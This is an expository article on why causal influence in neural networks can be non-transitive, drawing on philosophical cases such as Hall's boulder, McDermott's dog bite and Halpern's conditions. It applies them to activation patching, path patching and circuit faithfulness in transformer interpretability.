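# Non-transitive causal influence in neural networks and its consequences for circuit analysis

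## What does it mean to say that one part of a network affects another?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of neural networks by working out what their internal parts do. Much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which they overwrite the activation (the numerical output) of one part of a network, let the rest of the computation run, and see what changes. From many such experiments they assemble a circuit, a small subgraph of the network's computation that accounts for some behaviour, and they commonly draw it as a diagram of arrows from input to output. Causal influence in a neural network is non-transitive, which means that one part can affect a second, and the second can affect a third, without the first affecting the third. The first part often does affect the third, and a reader following the arrows can easily assume that it always does.

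Whether transitivity fails in a given case depends on what "affects" means, and papers on language models use the word for several different quantities. All of them require representing the network as a graph.

### The network as a graph

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A transformer takes a prompt split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

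Attention heads and MLP layers read from and add to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) writes the stream's value after attention layer i as x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …, where x is its value before the layer and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of that layer's heads. Because each layer adds to the stream, a vector that a head in the first layer wrote is still a term in the sum that a head in the last layer reads. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

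*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this view of the transformer, which leads directly to a directed acyclic graph. Each component (head or MLP layer) is a node, and an arrow runs from one component to another whenever the second reads the stream after the first has written to it. No arrow runs backwards, so there are no cycles. Arrows can skip layers, and there are many of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number for GPT-2 small at 32,000. The graph also depends partly on what the researcher chooses as nodes, which may instead be single neurons, learned features, or a separate copy of each head for every token position. All of these graphs are faithful to the same computation.

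### A causal model with nothing left out

A graph of this sort becomes a causal model once each node has an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Variables without an equation, such as the knob and the igniter, get their values from outside the model. An assignment of values to these variables is a *context*. In an acyclic model, the context determines the values of all the other variables. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value, such as Flame = 1, and leave the other equations unchanged.

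A transformer fits this scheme unusually well. The equation for a component is the function it computes, the prompt is the context, and the same prompt always yields the same logits. (Chance enters only afterwards, if a program draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities.) A network's computation graph omits nothing, whereas the grill model leaves out things such as the oxygen that the flame needs, and is correct only while they stay the same. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, and the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the computation graph as the full causal graph by definition. Interpretability researchers can also intervene exactly, by overwriting an array of numbers, whereas an epidemiologist needs a randomised trial to approximate this. So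 when a chain of causes in a network behaves oddly, hidden common causes are not the explanation.

C *counterfactually depends* on A, in a given context, if setting A to some other value would change C. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis.

Whether one variable affects another can depend on the context. If nobody presses the igniter, the flame stays at zero whatever the gas level. If somebody presses it, the flame depends on the gas level. The graph has an arrow from Gas level to Flame in both cases, because an arrow means only that changing the first variable would change the second under *some* setting of the other variables. In a transformer, nearly every component has an arrow to nearly every later one, so a researcher can learn very little from the graph alone about what depends on what when the model processes a particular prompt.

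The phrase "some other value" also matters because an experiment tries one replacement at a time. The pair of values it compares is its *contrast*. Finding no change in C under one contrast does not establish independence, since a different replacement might have changed C.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

Dependence is a yes-or-no matter, and researchers usually want to know how much. Take a graph with three variables, in which A has an arrow to B, B has an arrow to C, and A also has an arrow straight to C. Let the equations be

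B = 2A
C = A + 3B

and raise A from 0 to 1. If B responds as its equation dictates, B goes from 0 to 2 and C goes from 0 to 7. That is the *total effect* of A on C. If an experimenter pins B at 0 and raises A, C rises only to 1, which is the *direct effect*. And if the arrow from A to C carries the old value of A while B receives the new one, C rises to 6. This last quantity is a *path-specific effect*, which Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, explains roughly as the change in the effect if the change in the cause reached it along that path alone. His standard case is the birth-control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy; a single total figure would hide both facts.

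Because the equations in this example are linear, the effect through B is the product of the two coefficients along that path (2 × 3 = 6), and the effects along the two paths add up to the total (1 + 6 = 7). If we change the second equation to C = A + 3B + AB, the total effect becomes 9. The direct effect with B held at 0 is still 1, and the effect through B, with the direct path carrying the old value of A, is still 6. The remaining 2 comes from the product AB, which changes only when both paths carry their new values, so it belongs to neither path alone. The direct effect also depends on the value at which B is held, and is 3 when B is held at 2.

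In a nonlinear model, "the direct effect" is not fully defined until the values of the other variables are specified. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the standard treatment, in which variables off the chosen path take the values they would naturally have had, rather than values set by an experimenter. This definition reduces to the ordinary path coefficients in linear models but gives a new quantity in nonlinear ones. Transformers are nonlinear in both their attention heads and their MLP layers, so the same complication applies to them.

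The same effect can be called "total" or "indirect", depending on whether the cause is taken to be the component or the prompt. Mueller and colleagues reserve "total effect" for the change in the output when the whole prompt changes. They call the effect of changing one component an "indirect effect", because that component carries part of the prompt's influence. If the component is treated as the cause, however, the same effect is a total effect, because everything downstream of the component is free to respond.

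### Activation patching

Activation patching, the standard way to measure such effects in a language model, replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. Mueller illustrates it with subject–verb agreement. The model should favour "is" over "are" after "The manager" (the clean prompt) and "are" over "is" after "The managers" (the corrupted prompt). The measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

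Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores all the activations, then runs the clean prompt again, replacing one attention head's output with the vector it produced for "The managers". Every later component recomputes its activation from the altered residual stream. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 2.5, the head's effect is −1.5, a quarter of the gap between the two prompts. This is called *noising* because it puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. *Denoising* instead puts the head's clean output into the run on "The managers" to measure how far the difference rises from −2.

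Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising and denoising can give different answers. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for maintaining the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose a component fires only if two earlier ones both carry the right signal (an AND gate). Corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring just one input has no effect, so denoising finds neither. For an OR gate, the results are reversed. Denoising also makes late components look more important. The clean activation of a late head already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so pasting it in may restore the behaviour without showing which earlier components were responsible.

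The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which components patching identifies. "The manager" and "The managers" differ only in grammatical number, so patching between them identifies components that carry number. A component that represents only that a verb should come next has the same activation on both prompts, so swapping it has no effect, no matter how much the model's output depends on that component. Some researchers instead replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts, which identifies different components.

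Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the alternatives because the residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds a vector to the stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Two extra units of logit, by contrast, may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels out anything that favours "is" and "are" equally. It can still mislead, because a corrupted run favours the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages the model will weaken that bias and look like a partial recovery.

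Plain activation patching measures a component's total effect. To measure its effect along specific paths, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which sends the replacement value along chosen paths and keeps the original value on every other path out of the component. Unlike plain patching, this method can distinguish between two cases. In one, a head affects the output only through a second head. In the other, the first head affects the output directly, and the second reads from it and boosts or cancels its signal. Whether a path counts as direct depends on which components are chosen as nodes. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads, so their "direct" paths can pass through the MLP layers in between.

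### From graded effects to a circuit

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. They study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". The circuit for this task contains 26 attention heads.

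Causal effects vary in size, but a circuit must either include or exclude each arrow. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents a circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per arrow. A one keeps the clean signal on that arrow, and a zero substitutes the corrupted signal. Researchers usually use a threshold to convert measured effects into ones and zeros. The automated procedure of Conmy and colleagues removes an arrow if corrupting it shifts the model's output by less than τ, an amount the researcher picks in advance. It therefore removes arrows whose effects fall just below τ along with those that have no effect. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible later year, the procedure kept 68 of the 32,000 arrows.

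The result depends on the prompts as well as on τ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of the Pythia family, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different arrows but worked about equally well on one another's prompts, and a smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern. The absence of an arrow from a published circuit is therefore rather weak evidence that no influence runs along it.

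Wang and colleagues test a circuit by knocking out every node outside it, setting each to its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and measuring the average logit difference that remains. Let F(M) and F(C) be the scores of the full model and the circuit. The circuit is *faithful* if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Their circuit scores 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, retaining 87% of it. This figure depends on exactly what survives the knockout. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing arrow of a circuit's nodes, when the circuit itself contains only some of them, can inflate its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

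A more basic weakness of faithfulness is that a circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be only half of the explanation. This happens if a model runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. The second test, *completeness*, therefore requires that for every set K of nodes in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model leave similar scores, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. Either of the identical circuits fails this test, because removing all of its nodes leaves an empty circuit, while the full model can still do the task with the other one. There are far too many sets K to try them all. For the 26 heads, sets chosen at random or by type of head gave small discrepancies, but a search for large discrepancies found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. A simpler circuit, without several of the groups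 of heads, was if anything more faithful (it missed by 0.1) but clearly less complete.

Both tests compare the circuit with the whole model, and neither checks any particular chain of arrows inside the circuit. Suppose A is an early head, B a later one, and C the logit difference. A researcher patches A and finds that B's activation changes, then patches B and finds that C changes. Each of these is a *local effect* of one member of the chain on the next. The *end-to-end effect* is what happens to C when the researcher patches A and leaves everything in between free to respond. Mueller considers it natural but fallacious to assume that if A affects B and B affects C, then A must affect C.

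## How can A affect B, and B affect C, when A does not affect C?

Mueller illustrates the fallacy with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked. But the boulder did not affect whether he survived, since he would also have survived if it had stayed where it was.

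### Two routes that offset each other

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, turns the story into a causal model with three variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In arithmetic form, his equations are:

- Duck = Boulder
- Survives = 1 − Boulder × (1 − Duck)

The hiker dies only if the boulder falls and he fails to duck, as the second equation specifies. In the story, Boulder is 1, so Duck and Survives are also 1. Setting Boulder to 0 changes Duck to 0, so the first link holds. Setting Duck to 0 while keeping Boulder at 1 changes Survives to 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the second link holds too. But when Boulder is set to 0 and Duck is allowed to respond, Duck becomes 0 and Survives is 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, the same as before.

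The test of the second link, from ducking to survival, is done while the boulder is coming, so the hiker must duck to survive. Removing the boulder stops the hiker from ducking, but it also means the hiker no longer needs to duck.

The graph has two routes from Boulder to Survives. The boulder endangers the hiker along the direct arrow and protects him along the route through Duck. Path-specific effects measure more exactly how the two offset each other. If removing the boulder affects Survives only through Duck, the hiker does not duck, the boulder still hits him, and he dies, an effect of −1. If removing it affects Survives only along the direct arrow, he ducks unnecessarily and lives, an effect of 0. These effects sum to −1, but the total effect is 0. The remaining +1 belongs to neither route alone, like the contribution of the product AB in the earlier example, because the boulder's absence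 saves the hiker only if he is not ducking.

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, takes a second case from Hall. Billy is in hospital with a serious but non-fatal disease, and Monday's doctor gives him a dose of medicine. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had not, but as things are leaves him alone. This is fortunate, because two doses are lethal. Halpern leaves the equations to the reader. For the question of whether Billy is alive on Wednesday, they are:

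- Tuesday's dose = 1 − Monday's dose
- Alive = 1 − Monday's dose × Tuesday's dose

Billy gets a dose on Monday and none on Tuesday, and he lives. Without Monday's dose, the doctor on Tuesday would have given him one, so Monday's dose affects whether he gets a dose on Tuesday. If he had received a dose on both days, he would have died, so given Monday's dose, Tuesday's dose affects whether he lives. But Monday's dose does not affect whether he lives, because without it he would have had only Tuesday's dose, and one dose is harmless. The equations are the same as in the hiker example, with Monday's dose in place of the boulder and Tuesday's dose in place of a failure to duck.

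Halpern's own outcome variable distinguishes feeling fine, feeling sick and being dead on Wednesday. This finer scale doesn't change the result, because a single dose on either day leaves Billy fine by Wednesday. Measuring the outcome on Tuesday would change it, because Monday's dose cures him by Tuesday afternoon, when he would presumably still have been ill without it. Finding no end-to-end effect on one outcome therefore doesn't rule out an effect on another.

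Both stories may seem contrived, but Halpern finds the same structure in the body's control of its own temperature, an example he owes to Richard Scheines. Hot weather briefly raises a person's core temperature, the rise sets off sweating and other responses, and the responses bring the temperature back to normal. Nobody would say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. A simple model, in degrees Celsius, is:

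- Response = Heat
- Later temperature = 37 + Heat − Response

With Heat at 1, the later temperature is 37. If we block the response, it is 38, and if we remove the heat and let the response adjust, it is 37 again. Here the effects cancel by simple addition, with +1 along one route and −1 along the other. If the response removes only nine tenths of the heat, one degree of heat leaves the later temperature at 37.1. The end-to-end effect is then 0.1, about a tenth of the size of the effect along either route.

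### One route, but the wrong change

A case from the philosopher Michael McDermott fails for a different reason. A right-handed man intends to set off a bomb at noon by pressing a button. Shortly before noon a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. Hitchcock and Halpern both represent the press as a variable with three values: 0 for no press, 1 for a press with the right hand and 2 for a press with the left. The equations are:

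- Press = 1 + Bite
- Explosion = 1 if Press is 1 or 2, and 0 if Press is 0

In the story, Bite is 1, Press is 2 and Explosion is 1. Setting Bite to 0 changes Press from 2 to 1, so the press depends on the bite. Setting Press to 0 prevents the explosion, so the explosion depends on the press. But if we set Bite to 0 and let Press respond, Press becomes 1 and the bomb explodes anyway.

Only one route leads from the bite to the explosion, so no second influence offsets the first. The bite does not affect the explosion because the tests of the two links use different contrasts. Removing the bite replaces a left-handed press with a right-handed one, while preventing the explosion requires no press at all, which neither value of Bite produces. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition. Neither the function from Bite to Press nor the function from Press to Explosion is constant, but applying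 one after the other gives a constant function.

In the boulder case, by contrast, the changes match. Removing the boulder changes Duck from 1 to 0, and making that same change directly kills the hiker, but only the second test leaves the boulder in place. A researcher who finds that two links hold therefore needs to check, before joining them, both whether the first link produces the change that the second responds to and whether the second still works once the first cause has changed. Halpern gives conditions that deal with each problem.

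Cases like the dog bite are easy to make up. Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* adapts one from the philosopher Laurie Paul. Suzy falls while skiing and breaks her wrist. She can type but not write by hand, so she types a philosophy paper the next day, and a journal publishes it. The fall affects how she produces the paper, and the journal would not have published the paper if she had not produced it, but the fall hardly explains the publication.

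How a case fails can depend on how the modeller divides it into variables. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, use two yes-or-no variables for the press instead of one variable with three values:

- Left hand = Bite
- Right hand = 1 − Bite
- Explosion = 1 if either hand presses, and 0 otherwise

There are now two routes, and they offset each other because removing the bite replaces the left-handed press with a right-handed one. The same equations describe a train that an engineer diverts from the right-hand track to the left-hand one shortly before the two tracks rejoin. The diversion doesn't affect whether the train arrives.

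Hitchcock rejects the two-variable model of the dog bite because it implies that if an experimenter removed the bite and kept the man's right hand off the button, he would not press it at all, when a man who wanted an explosion would surely have used his left hand. Beckers and Vennekens think the two variables are legitimate, since a person can press a button with both hands. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether to treat an attention head's output as a single variable or divide it into several learned features. A broken chain may look like a mismatch of contrasts if the output is a single variable, and like two features that offset each other if it is divided.

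Whether A affects C also depends on which values the variables can take. Suppose the dog could also have mauled the man so badly that he could not press anything. Hitchcock points out that if the model includes this possibility, the explosion does depend on what the dog does. People who take the possibility seriously may well say that the bomb went off because the dog merely bit him.

### Overdetermination and preemption

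A related problem can occur without a causal chain. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have been enough to shatter it. The equation is Shatters = max(Suzy, Billy). Setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing. This is called *overdetermination*. Several causes are present and each is sufficient for the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on any one of them individually.

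Under overdetermination, testing even a single link fails to detect a cause. Beckers and Vennekens observe that adding steps between Suzy's throw and the bottle does not help, because the last step will always fail the test as long as Billy's rock is there. Overdetermination therefore leads researchers to leave out real causes. In a non-transitive chain, however, each link correctly passes its test, and the mistake is to infer from those results that the first member affects the last.

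Two neurons could overdetermine the activation of a third if either alone can drive it close to a ceiling. Mueller uses this example to argue that testing one component at a time will miss causes, but he acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

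In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) reserves the term overdetermination for cases in which the candidates have an equal claim to be causes. In *preemption*, one candidate brings about the effect and the other is only a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first, so Billy's passes through flying glass. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, yet the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Lewis responds by describing the effect more finely, since without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. But this adds many unwanted causes, because even the gravity of a distant planet slightly affects how a bottle breaks. Lewis proposes ignoring negligible differences and, where all the differences are small, comparing their sizes.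 Circuit researchers make the same kind of judgement when they set a threshold for which effects to count.

One type of preemption does contain a chain, and much of the philosophical argument about transitivity turns on it. In Hitchcock's version, a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim. A supervisor is standing by and would have fired if the trainee had not. With a variable for the bullet in flight, the equations are:

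- Bullet = Trainee
- Supervisor = 1 − Trainee
- Death = 1 if Bullet or Supervisor is 1, and 0 otherwise

The bullet depends on the trainee's shot. The death depends on the bullet, because if the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the supervisor, having seen the trainee shoot, would not have fired. But the death does not depend on the trainee's shot. The two-variable dog bite has the same equations, apart from the variable names. Yet most people say that the trainee caused the death, and most deny that the dog caused the explosion. If the equations contain everything relevant, one of these judgements must be wrong.

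### Is causation transitive?

Philosophers who argue about these cases agree that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, but they disagree about whether causation is, and so about whether the two are the same relation.

David Lewis made causation transitive by definition. On his original theory, A causes C if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. This explains why the trainee is a killer. It also implies that the boulder caused the hiker's survival and that the dog bite caused the explosion. Lewis accepted such consequences because he wanted a concept of causation that does not distinguish important causes from unimportant ones. *Causes of causes* (Broadbent, 2010) cites Lewis's list of the causes of a car crash, which includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, and whatever caused each of these. A defender of Lewis can say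 that the dog bite belongs on such a list too, and that calling it a cause sounds odd only because it is not worth mentioning.

That defence works better for remote causes, such as the birth of the driver's grandmother, than for the dog bite. Broadbent notes that the bite is close to the explosion in space and time, unusual, and news to most listeners, so it has the features that normally make a cause worth mentioning. Hitchcock adds that people recognise causation in the assassin story, even though finding the chain requires imagining a bullet vanishing in flight, which few people would do unprompted. They reject it in the boulder story, where the chain from boulder to ducking to survival is easy to see. This would be strange if people recognised causation by finding chains of dependence.

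Hall wanted to keep transitivity without these verdicts. He called it "one of the few indisputable a priori insights we have" into causation, and to save it he was willing to give up the assumption that dependence is enough for causation. In later work he separates two relations that are both called causation. One is counterfactual *dependence*. The other is *production*, in which one event brings about another, and only production is transitive. This distinction plausibly explains the hiker case. The boulder produces the ducking, by way of light that reaches the hiker's eyes. Survival only depends on the ducking, which prevents a collision that would have killed the hiker. Because the two steps involve different relations, we can't infer from them that the boulder caused the hiker's survival.

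The dog bite is harder to treat this way. Pressing the button surely produces the explosion, so anyone who holds that production is transitive must either deny that the bite produced the left-handed press or accept that it produced the explosion. Hall also says he is much more confident in the distinction than in his analysis of production. According to Beckers and Vennekens, he later stopped trying to save transitivity by denying that dependence is sufficient for causation. The distinction is also hard to apply in interpretability practice. Activation patching measures dependence, so a researcher would need some other kind of evidence to establish production.

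Broadbent thinks the best argument for keeping transitivity is that causal links appear to combine. If a throw causes a rock to hit a bottle, and the impact causes the bottle to break, then the throw broke the bottle *by* causing the impact. Touching is plainly not transitive, and its links do not combine in this way. If a book touches a cup and the cup touches a lamp, that has no bearing on whether the book touches the lamp. Anyone who denies that causation is transitive has to explain why the links of a causal chain so often do bear on whether the first event causes the last.

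Hitchcock denies that causation is transitive, and replaces chains of dependence with *active routes*. A route from A to C is active if changing A changes C while every variable that lies on another route between them, but not on this one, is held at its actual value. A is a cause of C if at least one active route connects them. In the assassin story, if the supervisor is held at not shooting, the victim lives without the trainee's shot, so the trainee is a cause. The dog bite has only one route to the explosion in Hitchcock's model, so there is nothing to hold fixed. The explosion does not depend on the bite, so the bite is not a cause.

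The boulder is not a cause either, but here the method gives its answer for a slightly awkward reason. With Duck fixed at 1, the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls, so the direct route is inactive. To test the route through Duck, one would like to fix the danger that travels along the direct arrow, but an arrow without variables on it has nothing to fix. Hitchcock himself describes this as resting on a loophole. Suppose we add a variable, Near, for the boulder's presence one metre from the hiker's head:

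- Duck = Boulder
- Near = Boulder
- Survives = 1 − Near × (1 − Duck)

If we fix Near at 1 and set Boulder to 0, the hiker does not duck and dies. The route through Duck is now active, so the boulder counts as a cause of his survival.

Hitchcock replies that the larger model is inappropriate because it requires us to take seriously a boulder that appears in front of the hiker without having fallen. He would accept the larger model and its conclusion if there were a hidden boulder launcher on the hillside, rigged to fire when the first boulder fell. Causation then depends partly on which possibilities people consider too far-fetched, which is hard to decide for a neural network because an experimenter can set any activation to any value. Path patching does not need the extra variable. It can send "no boulder" along the route through Duck and "boulder" along the direct arrow, and by this test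 the route through Duck matters. However, some interventions on networks do resemble the boulder from nowhere. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Replacing them with their average puts them at the centre of the circle, a point that no prompt would produce.

Broadbent has a different objection to active routes. Even if they give the right verdict in every case, they do not explain why causation is transitive when it is. He proposes a further requirement on causes, the reverse of Lewis's, that if the effect had not occurred, the cause would not have occurred. The boulder fails this requirement because it would still have fallen if the hiker had died. The bite fails too, because if the bomb had not exploded, there would be no reason to suppose that the dog had not bitten. However, the requirement involves reasoning backwards from effect to cause, which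 Lewis's theory normally forbids. Interventions cannot test it either, because overwriting a network's output leaves all the earlier activations unchanged.

Paul and Jonathan Schaffer try to defend transitivity against the counterexamples by describing causes more precisely. Paul takes causation to relate *aspects* of events. The dog bite caused the press to be left-handed, but the explosion resulted from other aspects of the press, such as its timing and force, which the bite did not cause. Because no single aspect links the bite to the explosion, there is no causal chain between them, and the case does not violate transitivity.

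Hall's objection, which Broadbent repeats, is a variant in which the bitten man orders an underling to press the button. An order and a press are hardly two versions of one event, so it is hard to say which event the dog's bite gave a new aspect. Aspects also help little with the boulder. One could describe ducking as a way of continuing to live, but then the boulder's speed and direction cause the ducking, and the ducking affects the hiker's later heartbeat and breathing, so the chain of aspects is unbroken.

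Schaffer adds contrasts to both cause and effect, so a full causal claim has four places: A rather than A* caused C rather than C*. Like the appeal to aspects, this resolves the dog-bite case. The bite rather than no bite caused a left-handed press *rather than a right-handed one*, and a left-handed press *rather than no press* caused an explosion rather than none. Because the press has a different contrast in each claim, the two claims together don't imply that the bite caused the explosion. Activation patching already has this form, so a researcher can check whether the contrasts match from one experiment to the next.

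In the boulder example, transitivity fails even when the contrasts match, at least with the variables used here. The boulder's falling rather than staying put caused the hiker to duck rather than stand upright, and ducking rather than standing upright caused him to survive rather than die. Yet the boulder's falling rather than staying put did not cause him to survive rather than die. A more elaborate contrast might help, such as standing upright *in front of a boulder*, but that brings the boulder's other route to the outcome, which bypasses ducking, into the description of the middle event.

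Beckers and Vennekens hold that causation is transitive except where transitivity conflicts with a principle they call asymmetry. Under this principle, if an event causes an effect, its absence would not have caused the same effect. They define causation using *contributing*, a weak relation that is always transitive. Roughly, an event contributes directly to an effect if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect, and indirectly through a chain of such steps. In their simplest definition, A causes C if A contributes to C and A's absence would not have contributed to C.

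The boulder contributes to the hiker's survival, because it is sufficient for ducking and ducking is sufficient for surviving. But the absence of a boulder would also have been sufficient for surviving, so the boulder is not a cause. The dog bite contributes to the explosion through the left hand, and its absence would have contributed through the right, so it is not a cause either. Beckers and Vennekens prove that when each event in a chain depends on the one before it, the last event depends on the first exactly when the absence of the first would not have contributed to the last. Both kinds of chain therefore break for the same reason, which is that the presence and the absence of the first event lead to the same result by different paths.

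It also removes the trainee from the list of causes. If he had not fired, his not firing would have contributed to the death through the supervisor. Beckers and Vennekens accept this result when the supervisor is certain to shoot and hit. They suggest that people call the trainee a cause because they reasonably assume that a real supervisor might miss or lose her nerve. The difference between the trainee and the dog then depends on how reliable the backup is, which they admit is partly subjective. They also admit that their simple definition cannot handle Suzy and Billy when Suzy's rock arrives first, because it does not account for timing.

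A trained network and a given prompt fully determine whether a backup would work. Suppose one component carries a signal, and a second would completely replace it whenever the first is missing. Under this definition, the first component is not a cause of the output, even when the network actually computed the output from that component's signal.

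## Under what conditions can a chain be trusted?

Whether the trainee killed the victim is a question about causation, but activation patching measures only dependence. The narrower question here is when C depends on A, given that B depends on A and C depends on B.

Halpern set out to find conditions that make this inference safe. His model of a safe case is a billiards shot in which the player hits one ball, which hits a second, which knocks a third into the pocket. He thinks most everyday causation is like this, and that people therefore assume causation is transitive and are surprised when it is not. His evidence is mostly introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, who found it hard to think of counterexamples even after he told them some exist.

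### From default values to a general condition

Let a, b and c be the actual values of A, B and C. The expression [A ← a′](B = b′) means that B takes the value b′ if an experimenter sets A to a′ and lets every other variable follow its own equation *in the same context*. C depends on A if [A ← a′](C = c′) holds for some a′ and some c′ different from c.

Halpern's Proposition 3.1 assumes that each variable has a default value, the one it has when nothing happens, and writes it as 0. If both links of the chain hold, then C depends on A provided that:

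- c ≠ 0
- [A ← 0](B = 0)
- [A ← 0, B ← 0](C = 0)

The proof that C depends on A starts with setting A to 0. This already brings B to 0, so forcing B to 0 as well changes nothing. C is 0 when both are set to 0, so it must also be 0 when A alone is. Since C is not actually 0, it depends on A. In billiards, if the player does nothing, the first ball stays still, and if the player does nothing and the first ball stays still, the second ball stays still too.

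The failed chains of the previous section do not meet these conditions. Without Monday's dose, Billy gets a dose on Tuesday, and without the bite, the man presses with his right hand, so in both cases setting A to its default does not bring B to its default. The boulder chain meets that condition, because without a boulder the hiker does not duck. But with no boulder and no ducking he is alive, just as he actually is, so no choice of default for his survival satisfies both remaining conditions.

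Many variables have no natural default. Halpern's example is a student whose A+ gets her into Cornell University, which leads her to move to Ithaca. With an A she would have gone to a different university in a different city, and with any other grade to a third. Proposition 3.2 handles such cases by replacing the zeros with any values that work. Given the two links, C depends on A if there are values a′, b′ and c′ such that:

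- c′ ≠ c
- [A ← a′](B = b′)
- [A ← a′, B ← b′](C = c′)

In the student example, a′ is a grade of A, b′ is the other university and c′ is the other city. Proposition 3.3 is the converse, that such values exist whenever C depends on A.

Together, these two propositions give necessary and sufficient conditions, but the conditions come close to restating that C depends on A. In the last condition, the experimenter sets B to the value it would have had anyway, so the condition holds exactly when [A ← a′](C = c′). This is the end-to-end dependence that the chain was supposed to establish, and a researcher has to change A and look at C to check it. The conditions also don't guarantee that the influence goes through B, since a direct arrow from A to C could carry all of it. A researcher can therefore use them to explain why a chain succeeded, but not to predict that one will. Halpern treats them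 as a starting point and says that the remaining task is to find other conditions that guarantee them.

Beckers and Vennekens prove a criterion for chains of dependence, which is that A's absence must not contribute to C. To apply it, someone still has to work out what the rest of the system would do without A.

### Full control and a bottleneck

Proposition 3.4 is more useful because a researcher can check its conditions without first measuring the end-to-end effect. If both links hold, C depends on A provided that:

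- for every value b′ that B can take, there is a value a′ of A such that [A ← a′](B = b′)
- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

The first condition gives A *full control* of B, and the second makes B a *bottleneck*. A causal path here is any route along the graph's arrows, whether or not it carries any influence in the present context.

The proof of the proposition starts from the second link. Since C depends on B, some value b′ of B would change C. Since A has full control of B, some value a′ of A brings B to b′. We still need to show that setting A to a′ has the same effect on C as setting B to b′ directly.

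Halpern compares the two experiments one variable at a time, working forward from B to C. If A has no path to an input of some variable Y along the way, then neither does B, because A has a path to B, so that input keeps its actual value in both experiments. If A does have a path to the input, the input must be B itself or lie downstream of B, since otherwise A could reach C without going through B. B equals b′ in both experiments, and the variables between B and Y have already been shown to match. All of Y's inputs therefore match, so Y matches too. Repeating this step shows that C also matches.

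The conditions separate the failed chains as follows.

| Chain | Does A have full control of B? | Is B a bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder → ducking → survival | Yes | No |
| Monday's dose → Tuesday's dose → alive | Yes | No |
| Heat → response → later temperature | Yes | No |
| Bite → press (three values) → explosion | No | Yes |
| Bite → left hand → explosion (two variables) | Yes | No |
| Grade → university → city | Yes | Yes |

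If B has only two values and depends on A, then A can bring about both values and so has full control over B. Full control can fail, as it does with the three-valued press, only if B has more than two values.

Neither condition is necessary. Halpern points out that when A reaches C by several paths, the effects may cancel, as in temperature control, but if they don't, C depends on A. He doubts that any weaker condition is both simple and sufficient.

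The full-control condition, at least, can be weakened, though Halpern does not point this out. The proof needs A to bring B to only one value, the b′ that changes C. Its comparison of the two experiments works for any a′, whether or not C changes. So if B is a bottleneck and changing A moves B from b to b′, that change has exactly the same effect on C as moving B from b to b′ by hand. A researcher who tests the second link using the change in B that A actually produces gets the end-to-end effect right, including its size.

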